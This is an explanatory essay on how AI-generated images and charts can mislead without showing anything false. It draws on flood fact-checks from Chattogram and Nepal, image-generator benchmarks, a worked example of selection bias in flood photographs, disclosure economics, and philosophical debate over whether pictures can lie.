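# Can generated images and multimodal outputs mislead while being literally accurate?

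## What it means for a generated picture to be accurate

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draw pictures, plot charts and illustrate their own written answers. By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Many of these images are open fantasy, some are forgeries, and others are harder to judge because they contain nothing false but still lead people to believe something false. An output is literally accurate if everything it explicitly shows or states is correct, whatever else it suggests, and misleading if it tends to produce a false belief in a reasonable audience. Whether a generated picture can be both depends on what accuracy means for an image that isn't a photograph.

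One test case is a picture shared during floods in Bangladesh. In July 2026, extreme rain and hill torrents flooded much of the Chattogram region. The journalist Anis Alamgir wrote on Facebook that images of the flooding had deeply distressed him, and attached a picture of people travelling by boat among half-submerged houses, with hills behind them and other boats passing over a sunken stretch of bridge. The post drew more than 4,500 reactions. In *Image shared to depict floods in Chattogram was AI-generated*, a fact-check for the research group Dismislab, Munmun used SynthID, an invisible watermark, to trace nearly the whole image to Google's AI tools. Alamgir's post did not say the image was AI-generated, but when a commenter asked where the photograph came from, he answered that it was an AI-generated symbolic image.

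The text of the post is easy to check, and the flood was real. Islam's *2 AI-generated images circulated as flood scenes from Chattogram* cites newspaper figures of 44 deaths and more than a million people affected. The picture is harder to check because nobody photographed these houses, yet floodwater had trapped more than 260,000 families, and scenes much like this one very probably existed. Whether a reader calls the picture false or a fair impression of the flood depends on whether they check it against a specific scene or against conditions in the flood generally.

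### How an image generator works

Isola (2023), in *Generative Models of Images*, explains image generators by comparing them with classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label such as "bird". A generator does the reverse, turning a label into a picture. Countless pictures fit the word "bird", so random numbers determine which one the generator produces. Isola likens these numbers to a hundred or more dice, one of which might control the bird's colour, another its size and another the angle of view. Each new roll gives a different bird that still matches the label.

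The best-known way to build such a system is diffusion. Engineers add random noise to real images, step by step, until only static remains, and train a model to reverse the process. The model can then start from fresh static and remove "noise" until an image appears. A separate component, trained on large numbers of captioned images to assess how well a text and a picture match, steers the process towards the user's prompt. Details the prompt leaves open depend on the random static and on the look of the training images. For example, a prompt for a flooded town with boats can hardly specify how high the water stands against each wall, so the height in the finished picture isn't based on any measurement.

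Some current image generators may not use diffusion. *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not say whether its Images 2.0 model uses diffusion, an autoregressive method (which builds a picture piece by piece in sequence) or a mix of the two. But any method has to fill in what the prompt leaves out.

What appears in a photograph does not depend on what the photographer believes is in front of the lens. The philosopher Kendall Walton concluded from this that photographs literally let people see the objects in them, a view that *Generative AI and photographic transparency* discusses in relation to AI images. A generated picture does not record a scene as a photograph does, but it can still draw on facts about the world. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the model's "thinking mode" can search the web and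 reason about a request before drawing, and the later Images 2.5 works from reference photos that users supply. A generator with these aids might draw a bridge in Chattogram that looks like the real one, but it would have no record of how high the water was there on a given afternoon.

The camera also determines what a photograph is a picture of. For a generated image, someone has to specify the subject, usually with a caption, headline or post. Philosophers disagree about whether such images depict anything on their own, and Masotti (2026), in *Depiction and synthetic images*, finds all the available theories unsatisfactory. In practice, a fact-checker can work out from how someone has used the picture what it is meant to show, and check it against that.

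### Accuracy about data, events and kinds of thing

A chart is accurate about data when its bars, points and labels match the table it comes from. Plotting software almost guarantees this match because it computes the height of each bar from a number. An image model produces something that looks like a bar chart without calculating the bar heights from the table. *PaperBanana* (2026), which presents a system for producing academic illustrations, compared the two methods in a case study. The image model's plots were more attractive but had more errors, including invented numbers and repeated elements. Even a chart that matches its table perfectly may give false information, because the table itself may be wrong.

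To be accurate about a particular event, a picture must also show things that were there, at that time and place, in that arrangement. If the Chattogram picture happened to match a street in another flooded city exactly, it would still be inaccurate as a picture of Chattogram. Reconstructions from evidence can partly meet this standard. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026), a study of factual errors in generated images, gives the example of the Statue of Liberty in 1890. The statue should be copper-brown, because its green patina had not yet formed, with seven spikes on the crown and a date in Roman numerals on the tablet. A generator might get all of that right, but a photorealistic version will also show a particular sky and perhaps particular boats in the harbour, for which nobody consulted any record. Because a photorealistic image fills the whole frame, while a line drawing can leave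 the harbour blank, a realistic reconstruction nearly always includes details its maker doesn't know to be true.

A textbook drawing of a heart represents hearts in general, not a particular person's, so it is accurate if it has the right chambers and vessels in the right places. Generated images can meet this standard, though not dependably. *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education* tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 22 scenarios in the imaging of children's heads and necks, and only 4 yielded an image that more than three-quarters of the eight radiologists accepted. All eight rated one reconstruction of a fractured skull as good enough for teaching, and seven accepted three scans of bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering. None of these images showed a real child, so any of them would be false if filed under a patient's name.

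Earlier models did much worse. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 study in which 33 health professionals rated 110 pictures of normal and malformed hearts from DALL-E 3, which OpenAI has since retired. They judged 80.8% of them anatomically incorrect or fabricated. Detail and clarity are poor guides to anatomical accuracy. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, four of the six generators matched the control images on detail and clarity, but all six scored significantly below the controls on anatomical accuracy.

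### Why following the prompt is a different matter

Developers often measure an image generator by how closely its pictures follow the prompt, but this doesn't answer any of the questions above. If a user asks for "all of Chattogram under water", the picture can match the prompt exactly even though the description is false.

A picture can also match an innocent prompt and still be factually wrong. People ask for "a molecule of ethanol" without specifying that it has two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, so a picture with the wrong atoms can still match the prompt. Lim and colleagues therefore define a fact, for this purpose, as something a checker can verify objectively from visible evidence, with the help of reliable sources where necessary. The bent shape of a water molecule counts as a fact under this definition, but the custom of colouring oxygen red does not.

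They then tested whether existing measures take such facts into account. For 99 science prompts, they paired a correct reference image with a DALL-E 3 image known to contain errors. One widely used measure, VQAScore, is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. It scored the correct image at least as high as the faulty one in only 37% of the pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Their own method lists facts that the prompt implies, checks the list against a reference image, and then tests the picture against it. This method ranked 73% of the pairs correctly.

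*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) measures separately how well image models include what was requested and how well they avoid unsupported additions. The benchmark breaks 1,300 published natural science illustrations into objects, labels, relations and layout, then scores how much of the requested content a generated version contains. A separate score, semantic precision, is the share of objects, labels and relations in the generated figure that either the prompt or the published original supports. GPT Image 2 ranked first of nine models in following instructions, with 0.664 out of 1, but scored 0.703 for precision, so roughly three in ten of these elements had no support. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro had the highest precision but ranked sixth in following instructions. An unsupported element may still be true, since the original figure may have left it out. But the rankings show that the model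 best at including what the user wants is not necessarily the best at avoiding unsupported additions.

### What a picture shows and what a viewer concludes

The shown content of a picture is what it makes visible. In Alamgir's post, this is water, boats, houses, hills and a bridge. Implied content is what the output leads an audience to conclude without showing or stating it. The post implies that someone stood at the water's edge with a camera, that the place was Chattogram, and perhaps that much of the region looked the same.

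Much of this comes from the photographic look alone. News organisations republished AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump with Black voters under red labels reading "FALSE" or "FAKE". In The Markup's *Trump, Kate, and a Misplaced Shark*, Sisi Wei, then the news site's editor, asks what was false about them, and whether someone had pasted Trump into a real photograph or only the smiles were invented. Wei notes that a photorealistic painting of the same scene would not strike people as a fake. Both would show the same content, but only the photograph-like version would imply that a camera had recorded a real meeting. More realistic models strengthen that implication, and OpenAI warns in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that, without safeguards, the new version's "heightened realism" could allow more convincing deepfakes.

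What a viewer ends up believing is a separate matter, and it depends on the viewer. Someone who lives beside the bridge will not be fooled about it. Wei tests a graphic by asking what impression a person would get from looking at it for one or two seconds, and keeps revising if that differs from what the maker intended. This test makes the maker responsible for that impression. It gives little weight to captions, which many people never read, and even less to a disclosure deep in a comment thread.

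One picture can give people both true and false beliefs. Alamgir's readers correctly believed that Chattogram was in serious trouble, and some of them went on to argue about relief. They may also have believed that boats were sailing over a drowned bridge. We therefore need a stronger standard than accuracy, which we can call truthfulness. A representation is truthful if it is accurate and also leaves its audience with a correct view of the question at issue, even if it omits much. The picture led people to the right view of whether the region needed help, but it was worthless for judging how deep the water was.

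### Misleading, lying, error and fabrication

On one influential account, lying requires a person to commit to something they believe is false, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can do that with a picture. But a picture can mislead without anyone intending it to, because misleading is a matter of effect. Alamgir openly answered the question about the picture's origin, and Munmun's account does not establish any wish to deceive. A reader who took the image for a photograph still had a false belief. An image model's output can likewise mislead whether or not the model can intend anything.

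An error is a mismatch between what a picture shows and what it is supposed to show, such as a heart with a missing chamber. It may mislead a student but not a cardiologist. Fabrication goes further and invents the subject itself, which makes the picture false even if the background is real. In September 2026, after real floods in Nepal, a picture of a house that had supposedly survived them spread widely. Full Fact's *Fake image of Nepal house goes viral* (2026) identified the picture as AI-generated. The house did not exist, so anyone who presented it as a survivor presented a falsehood. The shark that reappears in photographs of flooded streets after hurricanes, which Wei admits to having believed in during Hurricane Sandy, is also a fabrication.

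Fakes of this sort lie outside the question of literally accurate outputs, because the events they are shared to show never happened. The same holds for the two aerial views that Islam examined. Users posted them in July 2026 as proof that the whole city of Chattogram was being submerged, which was false, although the region did have severe flooding. Mixed cases have to be judged part by part, because they are relevant only to the extent that something in them is accurate. SynthID marked nearly all of one aerial view as generated, but only the middle and lower sections of the other as edited. Full Fact's *'Afghanistan earthquake' images used by major UK media outlets* found strong evidence of AI in two pictures that news organisations had run, but could not rule out that parts of them recorded real damage.

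Alamgir's picture is a borderline case. It was false as an apparent photograph of a place in Chattogram. If the post itself had included the words "AI-generated symbolic image", the picture would have represented a kind of scene, people in boats among flooded houses, and might have contained no error. Readers could still have concluded that most of the region looked like this. Whether they were right would depend on how common such scenes were, which they could not learn from the picture.

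## When leaving something out misleads

A picture of one flooded street leaves out every other street in the town and the hours before and after. Every picture, chart or paragraph leaves something out, so omission alone does not make an output misleading. An omission misleads if adding the missing fact would change the audience's answer to the question the output appears to address and bring that answer closer to what the full facts support.

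The condition about the full facts is necessary because adding a true fact can also mislead people. Readers who learn that the mayor has left town may conclude that the flood is severe, when the mayor left to attend a wedding.

### Three omissions from one photograph

Suppose a local news site publishes a genuine photograph of a street under a metre of water, with the headline "Flooding in the town". Most readers will take the photograph as showing how badly the town has flooded.

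The site does not name the family whose house is in the foreground. The name would matter to their relatives, but leaving it out is harmless because knowing it would not change anyone's estimate of the flooding.

The site also doesn't mention that nine in ten streets are dry. Many readers will have imagined a town mostly under water, and this fact would change their minds. Leaving it out misleads them, even though the photograph is genuine and the headline is true.

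The site also leaves out that this street floods to the same depth every July. Readers who take the headline as news of an unusual disaster need that fact, but those who want to know how much of the town is under water today don't. The editor and a critic could agree on everything about the flood and still dispute this omission, because they disagree about which question the photograph is meant to answer.

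In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for real news. They call a headline and image misleading if the full article would give readers a substantially different impression. In one example, the headline and image suggest a coordinated crackdown on lawbreakers, while the article focuses on public concern that the operations are too aggressive and affect ordinary immigrants. A language model classified 67% of the misleading cases in their test set as missing background or conditions.

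### How someone chose the picture

Often the missing fact is how someone picked this image or fact from all those they could have presented. The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in 1922 that every newspaper is "the result of a whole series of selections". In a flooded town, one photographer might stop at a random address, while another drives around until the water is deep enough. Their photographs could be identical but would be very different evidence about the town.

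Suppose a viewer knows that either 10% or 60% of a town's streets are flooded and, before seeing any pictures, gives the milder case an 80% chance. Out of 100 such towns, 80 would be mild cases and 20 severe. If each town supplied one photograph of a random street, the mild towns would produce 8 photographs of flooded streets (10% of 80) and the severe towns would produce 12 (60% of 20). Since 12 of these 20 photographs come from severe towns, a viewer who sees one should move from 20% to 60% belief in the severe case.

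If every photographer instead searches until they find a flooded street, all 100 towns will have a photograph of one. Only 20 of those photographs come from severe towns, so seeing one should leave a viewer's belief in the severe case at 20%. A viewer who assumes the street was chosen at random will be three times as confident in the severe case as the evidence warrants, even though the photograph is accurate.

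Between these extremes, the right conclusion depends on how many streets the photographer checked. In the table below, the photographer passes a given number of random streets and publishes a photo of a flooded one if there is any, and the viewer knows this.

| Streets the photographer passed | Chance of finding a flooded one, mild case | Chance of finding a flooded one, severe case | Correct belief in the severe case |
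|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 41% | 99% | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | almost 100% | 28% |
| 50 | 99% | almost 100% | 20% |

Viewers rarely know how the photographer chose the scene. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the photographer stopped at random or searched for water should estimate about 27%. This is well below 40%, the midpoint of 20% and 60%, because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence that the photographer searched for water.

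### Pictures made to order

Even a carefully chosen photograph of a flooded street proves that at least one street is flooded, because the photographer had to find it. Someone with an image generator can produce the same picture from a prompt whether 60% of the streets are flooded, 10% or none. In economic models of disclosure, such as the one in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), a message counts as verifiable only if it contains the truth, so the facts limit what a sender can show. Generated pictures aren't limited in this way. The same picture is equally available in mild and severe towns, so belief in the severe case should stay at 20%, and the picture cannot even rule out that the town is dry.

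Any evidence a generated picture offers has to come from outside the picture. When Anis Alamgir posted the generated scene of Chattogram, readers learned that a journalist considered the flooding serious, which had some value as testimony. Similarly, if someone surveyed every street and asked a generator to draw one with the median depth of water, the result could be quite informative. But viewers would have to know about the survey, because someone who had never seen the town could write a prompt that produced the same picture.

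### What sceptical audiences infer from silence

Audiences can partly protect themselves by asking what the sender would have shown if the facts had been different. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a survey of research on disclosure, the economist Paul Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a low projected lifetime cost, including fuel. A wary customer will wonder what other charts the salesman could have brought.

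In 1981, Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, separately showed that if customers are wary enough, a seller gains nothing by staying silent. Suppose inspectors give equal numbers of restaurants hygiene scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each owner decides whether to display the score. If nobody does, diners assume an average of 2.5, so owners with a 3 or a 4 do better by displaying theirs. Diners then know that the remaining restaurants have a 1 or a 2, an average of 1.5, so owners with a 2 display theirs as well. Only owners with a 1 have no reason to display their score, so diners can assume that any restaurant not displaying a score has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

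By the same reasoning, an alarming photograph can reassure a viewer. Suppose a campaigner wants to cause alarm, and everyone knows that the campaigner has a survey of every street. If the survey showed that 60% were flooded, the campaigner would publish it. If the campaigner publishes a single photograph instead, a fully sceptical viewer would infer the milder case, and their belief in the severe one would fall from 20% to almost nothing. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) examines a related problem in politics and organisations, where someone's choice to propose one policy out of many can count against that policy. In its model, both sides may prefer a random choice to a strategic one.

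But most pictures online do not meet the conditions for unravelling. The audience must know that the sender is informed and that disclosure costs nothing, according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026). A passer-by with a phone may have no survey to publish, so the audience can infer very little from their silence about the other streets. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling also fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the sender holds and the sender cannot prove there is no more. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) adds the case of partial verifiability, where some senders have no message that distinguishes them from all the others. A photographer in a mildly flooded town is in this position, because no single photograph of a street could prove that most other streets are dry.

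*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models a sender whose observations are exact but may be out of date, and who can pay to certify their age. Under its assumptions, any positive cost, however small, rules out full disclosure, so senders certify the fresher observations and leave the stalest ones undated. By this logic, viewers should suspect that an undated flood photograph is old, even if it was accurate when taken.

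### How sceptical people are in practice

In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, informed senders chose whether to reveal what they knew to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Receivers were sceptical when senders withheld information, but many were not sceptical enough unless they had repeated feedback.

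The closest test of the flood calculation is a game that Farina, Fréchette and colleagues ran with 414 students in New York (*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, 2026). An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow one, and the other balls had a B, C or D. A sender saw the urn's colour, drew some balls and showed a few to a receiver, who estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders could not fake a ball. They earned more the higher the estimate was, whatever the urn's colour, while receivers earned more for accuracy.

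When the sender had drawn only one ball, an A, receivers put the chance that the urn was red at 82% on average, almost exactly what the contents of the urns imply. When the sender had picked the A from 50 draws, that A should have counted for very little, because 50 draws from a yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time. Receivers lowered their estimates, but only to 64%. The ideal estimate was somewhat above 50%, since some senders had refused to show an A that would deceive. Even allowing for this, receivers' estimates were about 10 percentage points too high on average.

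Receivers made errors of similar size when senders showed nothing, but senders with plenty to choose from almost never did that, because they could usually show good evidence instead. A rule forcing them to show something would therefore have changed little, and Farina and colleagues conclude that selection was the bigger problem overall.

Showing more evidence helped only when the pool was small. With 10 draws, letting senders show three balls instead of one raised the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 draws it made no significant difference, since senders could usually find three good balls as easily as one. If the same holds for pictures, three photographs of flooded streets are little better than one when the photographer had hundreds to choose from.

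Farina and colleagues classed 17% of senders as "deception averse" in the game with 50 draws and three balls to show. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, and earned less as a result. How sceptical a receiver should be therefore depends partly on how many senders behave this way.

Some people seem to ignore the fact that what they see has been selected. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and used its average as an estimate for the whole population. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models an audience that does this, but acknowledges that experiments suggest people have too little scepticism rather than none. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could reveal two attributes instead of one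 disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious about anything left out, but the receivers did not become more suspicious.

These experiments used abstract games, so the 10-point error is not an estimate for flood photographs. In the urn game, the students knew how many balls the sender had drawn and what the sender wanted, and they learned the truth after each of 30 rounds. Someone who sees a flood photograph in a feed usually has none of this information, which is a reason to expect larger errors outside the laboratory.

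### Influence without deception

Choosing evidence to persuade does not always mislead. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants only to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge sees these choices, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full results.

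With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 in 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a less discriminating investigation, which incriminates those 30 and also 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100.

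The judge has understood the evidence correctly. She thinks 60 of the 100 defendants each have a 50% chance of being guilty and the other 40 have none, which averages out to the true rate of 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can design evidence to produce any set of beliefs in a rational audience, as long as those beliefs average out to what the audience believed at the start. But the judge still makes 30 mistakes per 100 cases, as many as she would without evidence, because she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

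The same average separates honest from misleading influence in the flood example. With randomly chosen streets, 20 of the 100 towns produce a picture of a flooded street, which should raise belief in the severe case to 60%. The other 80 produce a picture of a dry street, which should lower it to 10%. The average is 20%, as it should be. If photographers search for water and viewers assume they don't, every town produces a picture of a flooded street, and viewers' belief rises to 60% every time. With no pictures of dry streets to lower the average, viewers predictably overestimate the chance of the severe case.

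The omission test should cover only facts that the sender had or could readily have supplied, including the selection rule. Otherwise it would count the prosecutor's honest report as misleading, because a decisive forensic test would have changed half of the convictions. Nobody ran that forensic test, so the prosecutor is not holding back its result, and the judge has already allowed for its absence. The same report would mislead her if she wrongly believed that the investigation was exhaustive. She would then treat each incriminating result as proof of guilt, and learning how the prosecutor had designed the investigation would cut her confidence from 100% to 50%.

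### Whose belief counts

One objection is that whether a picture misleads seems to depend on the viewer. Local people know more than strangers, and viewers start from different beliefs. If they all take the picture for a random sample, someone who first gave the severe case a 2% chance will move to 11%, and someone who gave it 50% will move to 86%.

Part of the error doesn't depend on the viewer, though. Both people multiplied their odds of severe flooding by six, because a random street is six times as likely to be flooded in the severe case as in the mild one. If the photographer had searched for water, the photo should not have changed either person's odds. In that case, both misread the evidence by the same factor, even though they ended up with very different beliefs.

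For the rest, it helps to specify an audience and a question. A reasonable audience is the people an output is likely to reach, with their usual knowledge and attention, rather than the most gullible viewer or a flood engineer. Li and colleagues cite research finding that people share more than 75% of news links on social media without clicking on them, so a publisher can't assume that the article will correct an impression left by the headline and image. Once researchers have specified the audience, they can measure what it believes, as consumer surveys do in advertising disputes.

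The question an image is meant to answer is often explicit. If someone asks an AI system how much of a town is under water, anyone judging the illustrated answer can check whether it answers that question. A caption such as "the worst-hit street" narrows the question and also shows how the image was chosen.

Some evidence suggests that people can agree once these things are specified. Li and colleagues asked three people to judge news headlines and images against the full articles, and their agreement was at least 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. However, the researchers had already discarded every case on which two AI models disagreed, so this shows agreement only about clear cases. The photograph of the street that floods every July might well have been among those discarded. If its publisher never makes clear whether the photograph is meant to show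 today's water level or an unusual disaster, reasonable people can still disagree about whether it misleads.

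## Whether pictures can lie, or only mislead

A news site that publishes a genuine photograph of the one flooded street in a mostly dry town can defend itself by saying it never claimed the rest of the town was flooded. Speakers who mislead with true words use the same defence. Whether it works for pictures depends on what is part of the picture's content and what the viewer infers from it, and philosophers who study lying disagree about how to separate the two.

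### What a speaker says and what a speaker implies

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what speakers say from what they imply, which he called conversational implicature. Viebahn (2021), in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, illustrates the difference with a doctor whose dying patient asks how her son is. The doctor saw the son healthy the day before but knows he has since been killed. "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" is true, but the woman will conclude her son is well, because she assumes the doctor is trying to answer her question and would mention any bad news.

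Grice noted that a speaker can cancel an implicature. The doctor could add "but he died last night" to the true answer without contradicting herself, though not to "He's fine".

### A kiss and some boxes

Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, describes a similar pair of cases with pictures. In the first, Martha wants Nora to believe, falsely, that Oscar and Paula kissed, so she doctors a photograph to show them kissing and sends it without comment. In the second, Oscar and Paula have moved into the same flat but are not a couple. Martha sends Nora genuine photographs of them standing outside the flat and carrying boxes in, so that Nora will think they are a couple. Viebahn thinks Martha lies with the doctored photograph but only misleads with the genuine ones.

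Many philosophers define lying as saying something false in words, so they would deny that anyone can lie with a picture alone. In 1997, the British newspaper The Mirror printed an edited photograph in which Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed seemed about to kiss, though in the original they faced different directions. By that definition, the newspaper deceived its readers with the picture but did not lie.

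Viebahn defines lying as communicating something one believes to be false and committing oneself to it, so people can lie with a hint or a picture as well as a sentence. He takes committing to a claim to mean accepting a responsibility to defend that one knows it. Someone who says "The capital of Paraguay is Asunción" accepts that responsibility, while someone who adds "I think" only has to defend believing it.

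Viebahn tests whether someone has made such a commitment by asking how they could answer a challenge. If Nora asks Martha how she knows about the kiss, Martha has to defend the claim or take it back. But Martha can dismiss the question of how she knows that Oscar and Paula are a couple, because she only showed them moving in and never claimed that they were a couple.

Manuel García-Carpintero, another philosopher of language, agrees that a liar must be committed to something they believe to be false, but adds that the liar must also make it explicit, by saying it in a sentence or showing it in a picture. Hitchcock's *Frenzy* shows a man attacking one woman but only implies that he later attacks another, when he takes her up to his flat, the door closes and the camera backs away down the stairs. Martha's doctored photograph shows a kiss, but nothing in the photographs of the boxes shows a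 romance.

Both philosophers therefore reach the same verdicts on Martha, but they can disagree when someone is firmly committed to something they only imply. Suppose Nora first asks, "Are Oscar and Paula a couple?", and Martha replies by sending the photographs of the boxes. García-Carpintero thinks she may be just as committed as if she had said yes, but he would still call this misleading rather than lying, because the photographs do not show a couple. For Viebahn, whether she lied depends on whether she can still consistently deny having made the claim.

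García-Carpintero argues that deniability cannot separate lies from misleading statements. Even after sending the doctored picture of the kiss, Martha could say that she was only passing on a picture someone had sent her. Viebahn doubts that this reply is consistent, since Martha made the picture herself, but García-Carpintero's argument doesn't depend on that one excuse. If deniability means having some excuse that saves face, liars often have one. If it means having an excuse that an informed judge would accept, Martha has none when she answers Nora's direct question with the boxes. Pepp's *What Is the Commitment in Lying* (2022) also argues that Viebahn has not adequately explained the commitment involved.

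This is a serious problem for the test, but requiring explicitness has a drawback too. Viebahn describes a gardener, Ada, who has had a terrible crop and tells a friend, "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears." Many people would call that a lie about her crop, although nobody takes the words literally. García-Carpintero can reply that the metaphor is so worn that it now literally means a large crop. That reply is harder to make if Ada uses an image generator to draw herself up to the neck in tomatoes. She doesn't expect anyone to believe what the picture shows, and it only implies what she does want believed, that she had a great crop. She has misled her friend without lying by García-Carpintero's definition, but she may well have lied by Viebahn's.

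### What ordinary people call a lie

Philosophers on both sides want their definitions to fit ordinary usage, which researchers can test. In *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023) gave 623 participants stories about people deceiving others with words or pictures. Some stories resembled the doctored kiss and others the boxes, and each story about a picture included the picture. Participants could answer that a character had misled someone without lying.

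Participants clearly classed the doctored pictures as lies, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those for spoken lies. Ratings for cases like the boxes did differ significantly, but they were closer to those for pictorial lies than to those for misleading words. People seem to distinguish lying from misleading less sharply in pictures than in words, so "the photograph is genuine" may be a weaker excuse in practice than "what I said was true".

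The results are evidence against the view that lying requires words, but they don't support Viebahn over García-Carpintero, because the two agree about these cases. Judgements also depend on what participants know about the deceiver. In an earlier study by Weissman and Terkourafi of spoken implicatures, participants on average judged the speaker to be lying in only 2 of 15 stories. When Wiegmann rewrote the stories to state that the speaker meant to deceive, the number rose to 9. Martha's story states her intention, but people who see a picture online rarely know why the sender chose it.

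### How much a picture shows

García-Carpintero's account requires pictures to have explicit content. One objection is that pictures do not express propositions, the true or false claims that sentences state. A photograph of a street contains many details but no grammar, and it is hard to see how a picture could express "there is no boat here" rather than leave the boat out.

García-Carpintero replies that a proposition is just a way the world might be. The sentence "two people are kissing" and a picture of two people kissing can both represent the world as being the same way, much as a novel and its film adaptation can tell the same story. Pictures express some things, such as negation, badly, but that is a limit of the medium.

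A more modest reply is that the person using the picture supplies what the picture lacks. According to *How to Do Things with Pictures*, some analytic philosophers have held that a labeled picture can, like a declarative sentence, make a true or false assertion. Viebahn can accept this reply more easily than García-Carpintero can, because Viebahn's definition does not require the picture itself to express what its sender communicates.

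Even if pictures have content, they may have little of it. On one view, a picture's core content comes from projection. Straight lines run from every visible point in a scene, through a flat sheet, to a single viewpoint. The marks they make on the sheet form the picture, and the picture fits any scene that would produce the same marks. A point at height *Y* and distance *Z* from the viewpoint lands at a height proportional to *Y*/*Z*. A person 1.8 metres tall at 10 metres looks as tall as an 18-centimetre doll at 1 metre, because both ratios are 0.18.

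Many scenes could produce the same picture. A photograph of a flooded street could look identical to one of a tabletop model with the right proportions and colours, or of a flat print held up in front of the lens. The picture alone does not establish how deep the water is either. Viewers judge the depth from doors and car wheels, which they assume are normal size.

Literal accuracy would be a very weak standard if it required only a match of this kind. A photograph of a scale model of a flooded town would count as accurate, and everything that mattered to a viewer, even that the picture shows a town, would only be implied. Most philosophers who work on the subject therefore hold that pictures have richer content, closer to what people would say they see, such as houses, boats and brown water.

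Philosophers disagree about whether pictures can show particular individuals. If a picture can show only general things, Martha's doctored photograph shows two people of a certain appearance kissing, and she merely implies that they are Oscar and Paula. By García-Carpintero's definition, she would then seem to be misleading Nora about who kissed, not lying. He prefers theories in which pictures can show specific people, which avoid this result. The question is harder for generated pictures because no camera ties the image to a particular couple.

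### When an accurate photograph makes a false claim

A sender may also present an accurate picture of one scene as a picture of another. In Viebahn's example, a boy who is skipping school sends his mother an unedited photograph of himself at school, taken the day before. Viebahn calls this a target-lie, because the falsehood concerns the scene the picture is supposed to show. The doctored kiss is a content-lie. In Viebahn's experiment with Wiegmann, participants rated both kinds as lies to about the same degree.

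*Truth and directness in pictorial assertion* (Lewerentz and Viebahn, 2023) explains this by distinguishing two ways people can use a picture indirectly. They can communicate something other than what it shows, or apply it to a scene other than the one it directly represents. This also explains why an old photograph can seem suspect even when the claim is true. If the boy really is at school today, his mother forms a true belief from yesterday's photograph, but she would probably object if she learned when he took it.

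Judging whether a photograph is literally accurate requires comparing it with a scene, and the photograph alone may not determine which scene. The same photograph can be accurate in a family album but false as an answer to "Where are you now?"

### Does a photographic look show a camera?

Anis Alamgir's generated picture of the Chattogram flood looked like a photograph, and at least one reader asked where it was taken. If looking like a photograph counts as a claim that a camera was there, that claim was false, even if the picture showed the flood accurately, but if the look only implied this, the picture could still be literally accurate.

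The better argument is that a generated image only implies that a camera took it. A black-and-white photograph does not show a grey world, because viewers know that the missing colour comes from how the picture represents things. The same is true of grain, lens blur and flash glare. An "AI-generated" label also contradicts nothing in the frame, so the maker can use one to cancel the implication, just as the doctor can add her bad news without contradicting herself. A label reading "there are no boats in this picture" would contradict an image that visibly showed boats.

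But implied content of this kind can be very close to a claim. In Viebahn's example, Harry asks Rosa, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?", although he knows that John has no car. Harry takes John's ownership for granted without stating it, and Viebahn counts this as a lie. García-Carpintero also allows lies of this type, because the wording itself conveys the assumption. If a photographic look conventionally signals that a picture came from a camera, then someone who posts a realistic generated flood as "Chattogram this morning" may similarly be taking a falsehood for granted.

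The strength of that convention depends on the setting. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) argues that photographs have authority because viewers associate them with optical capture, and warns that people who receive a coherent image in a social feed or an institution may treat it as proof. An insurer who asks for a photograph of a damaged roof has good reason to expect that a camera recorded it, while a visitor to an online gallery of fantasy art has no such reason.

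The convention may also weaken as fakes become common. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), the philosopher Don Fallis argued that videos will carry less information once people can fake them easily. A reply, *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022), accepts that false alarms and false beliefs may become more likely but holds that the threat to knowledge could still be negligible. If viewers stopped expecting realistic pictures to come from cameras, a realistic style would no longer mislead them about a picture's origin, but they would also lose a reason to believe genuine photographs.

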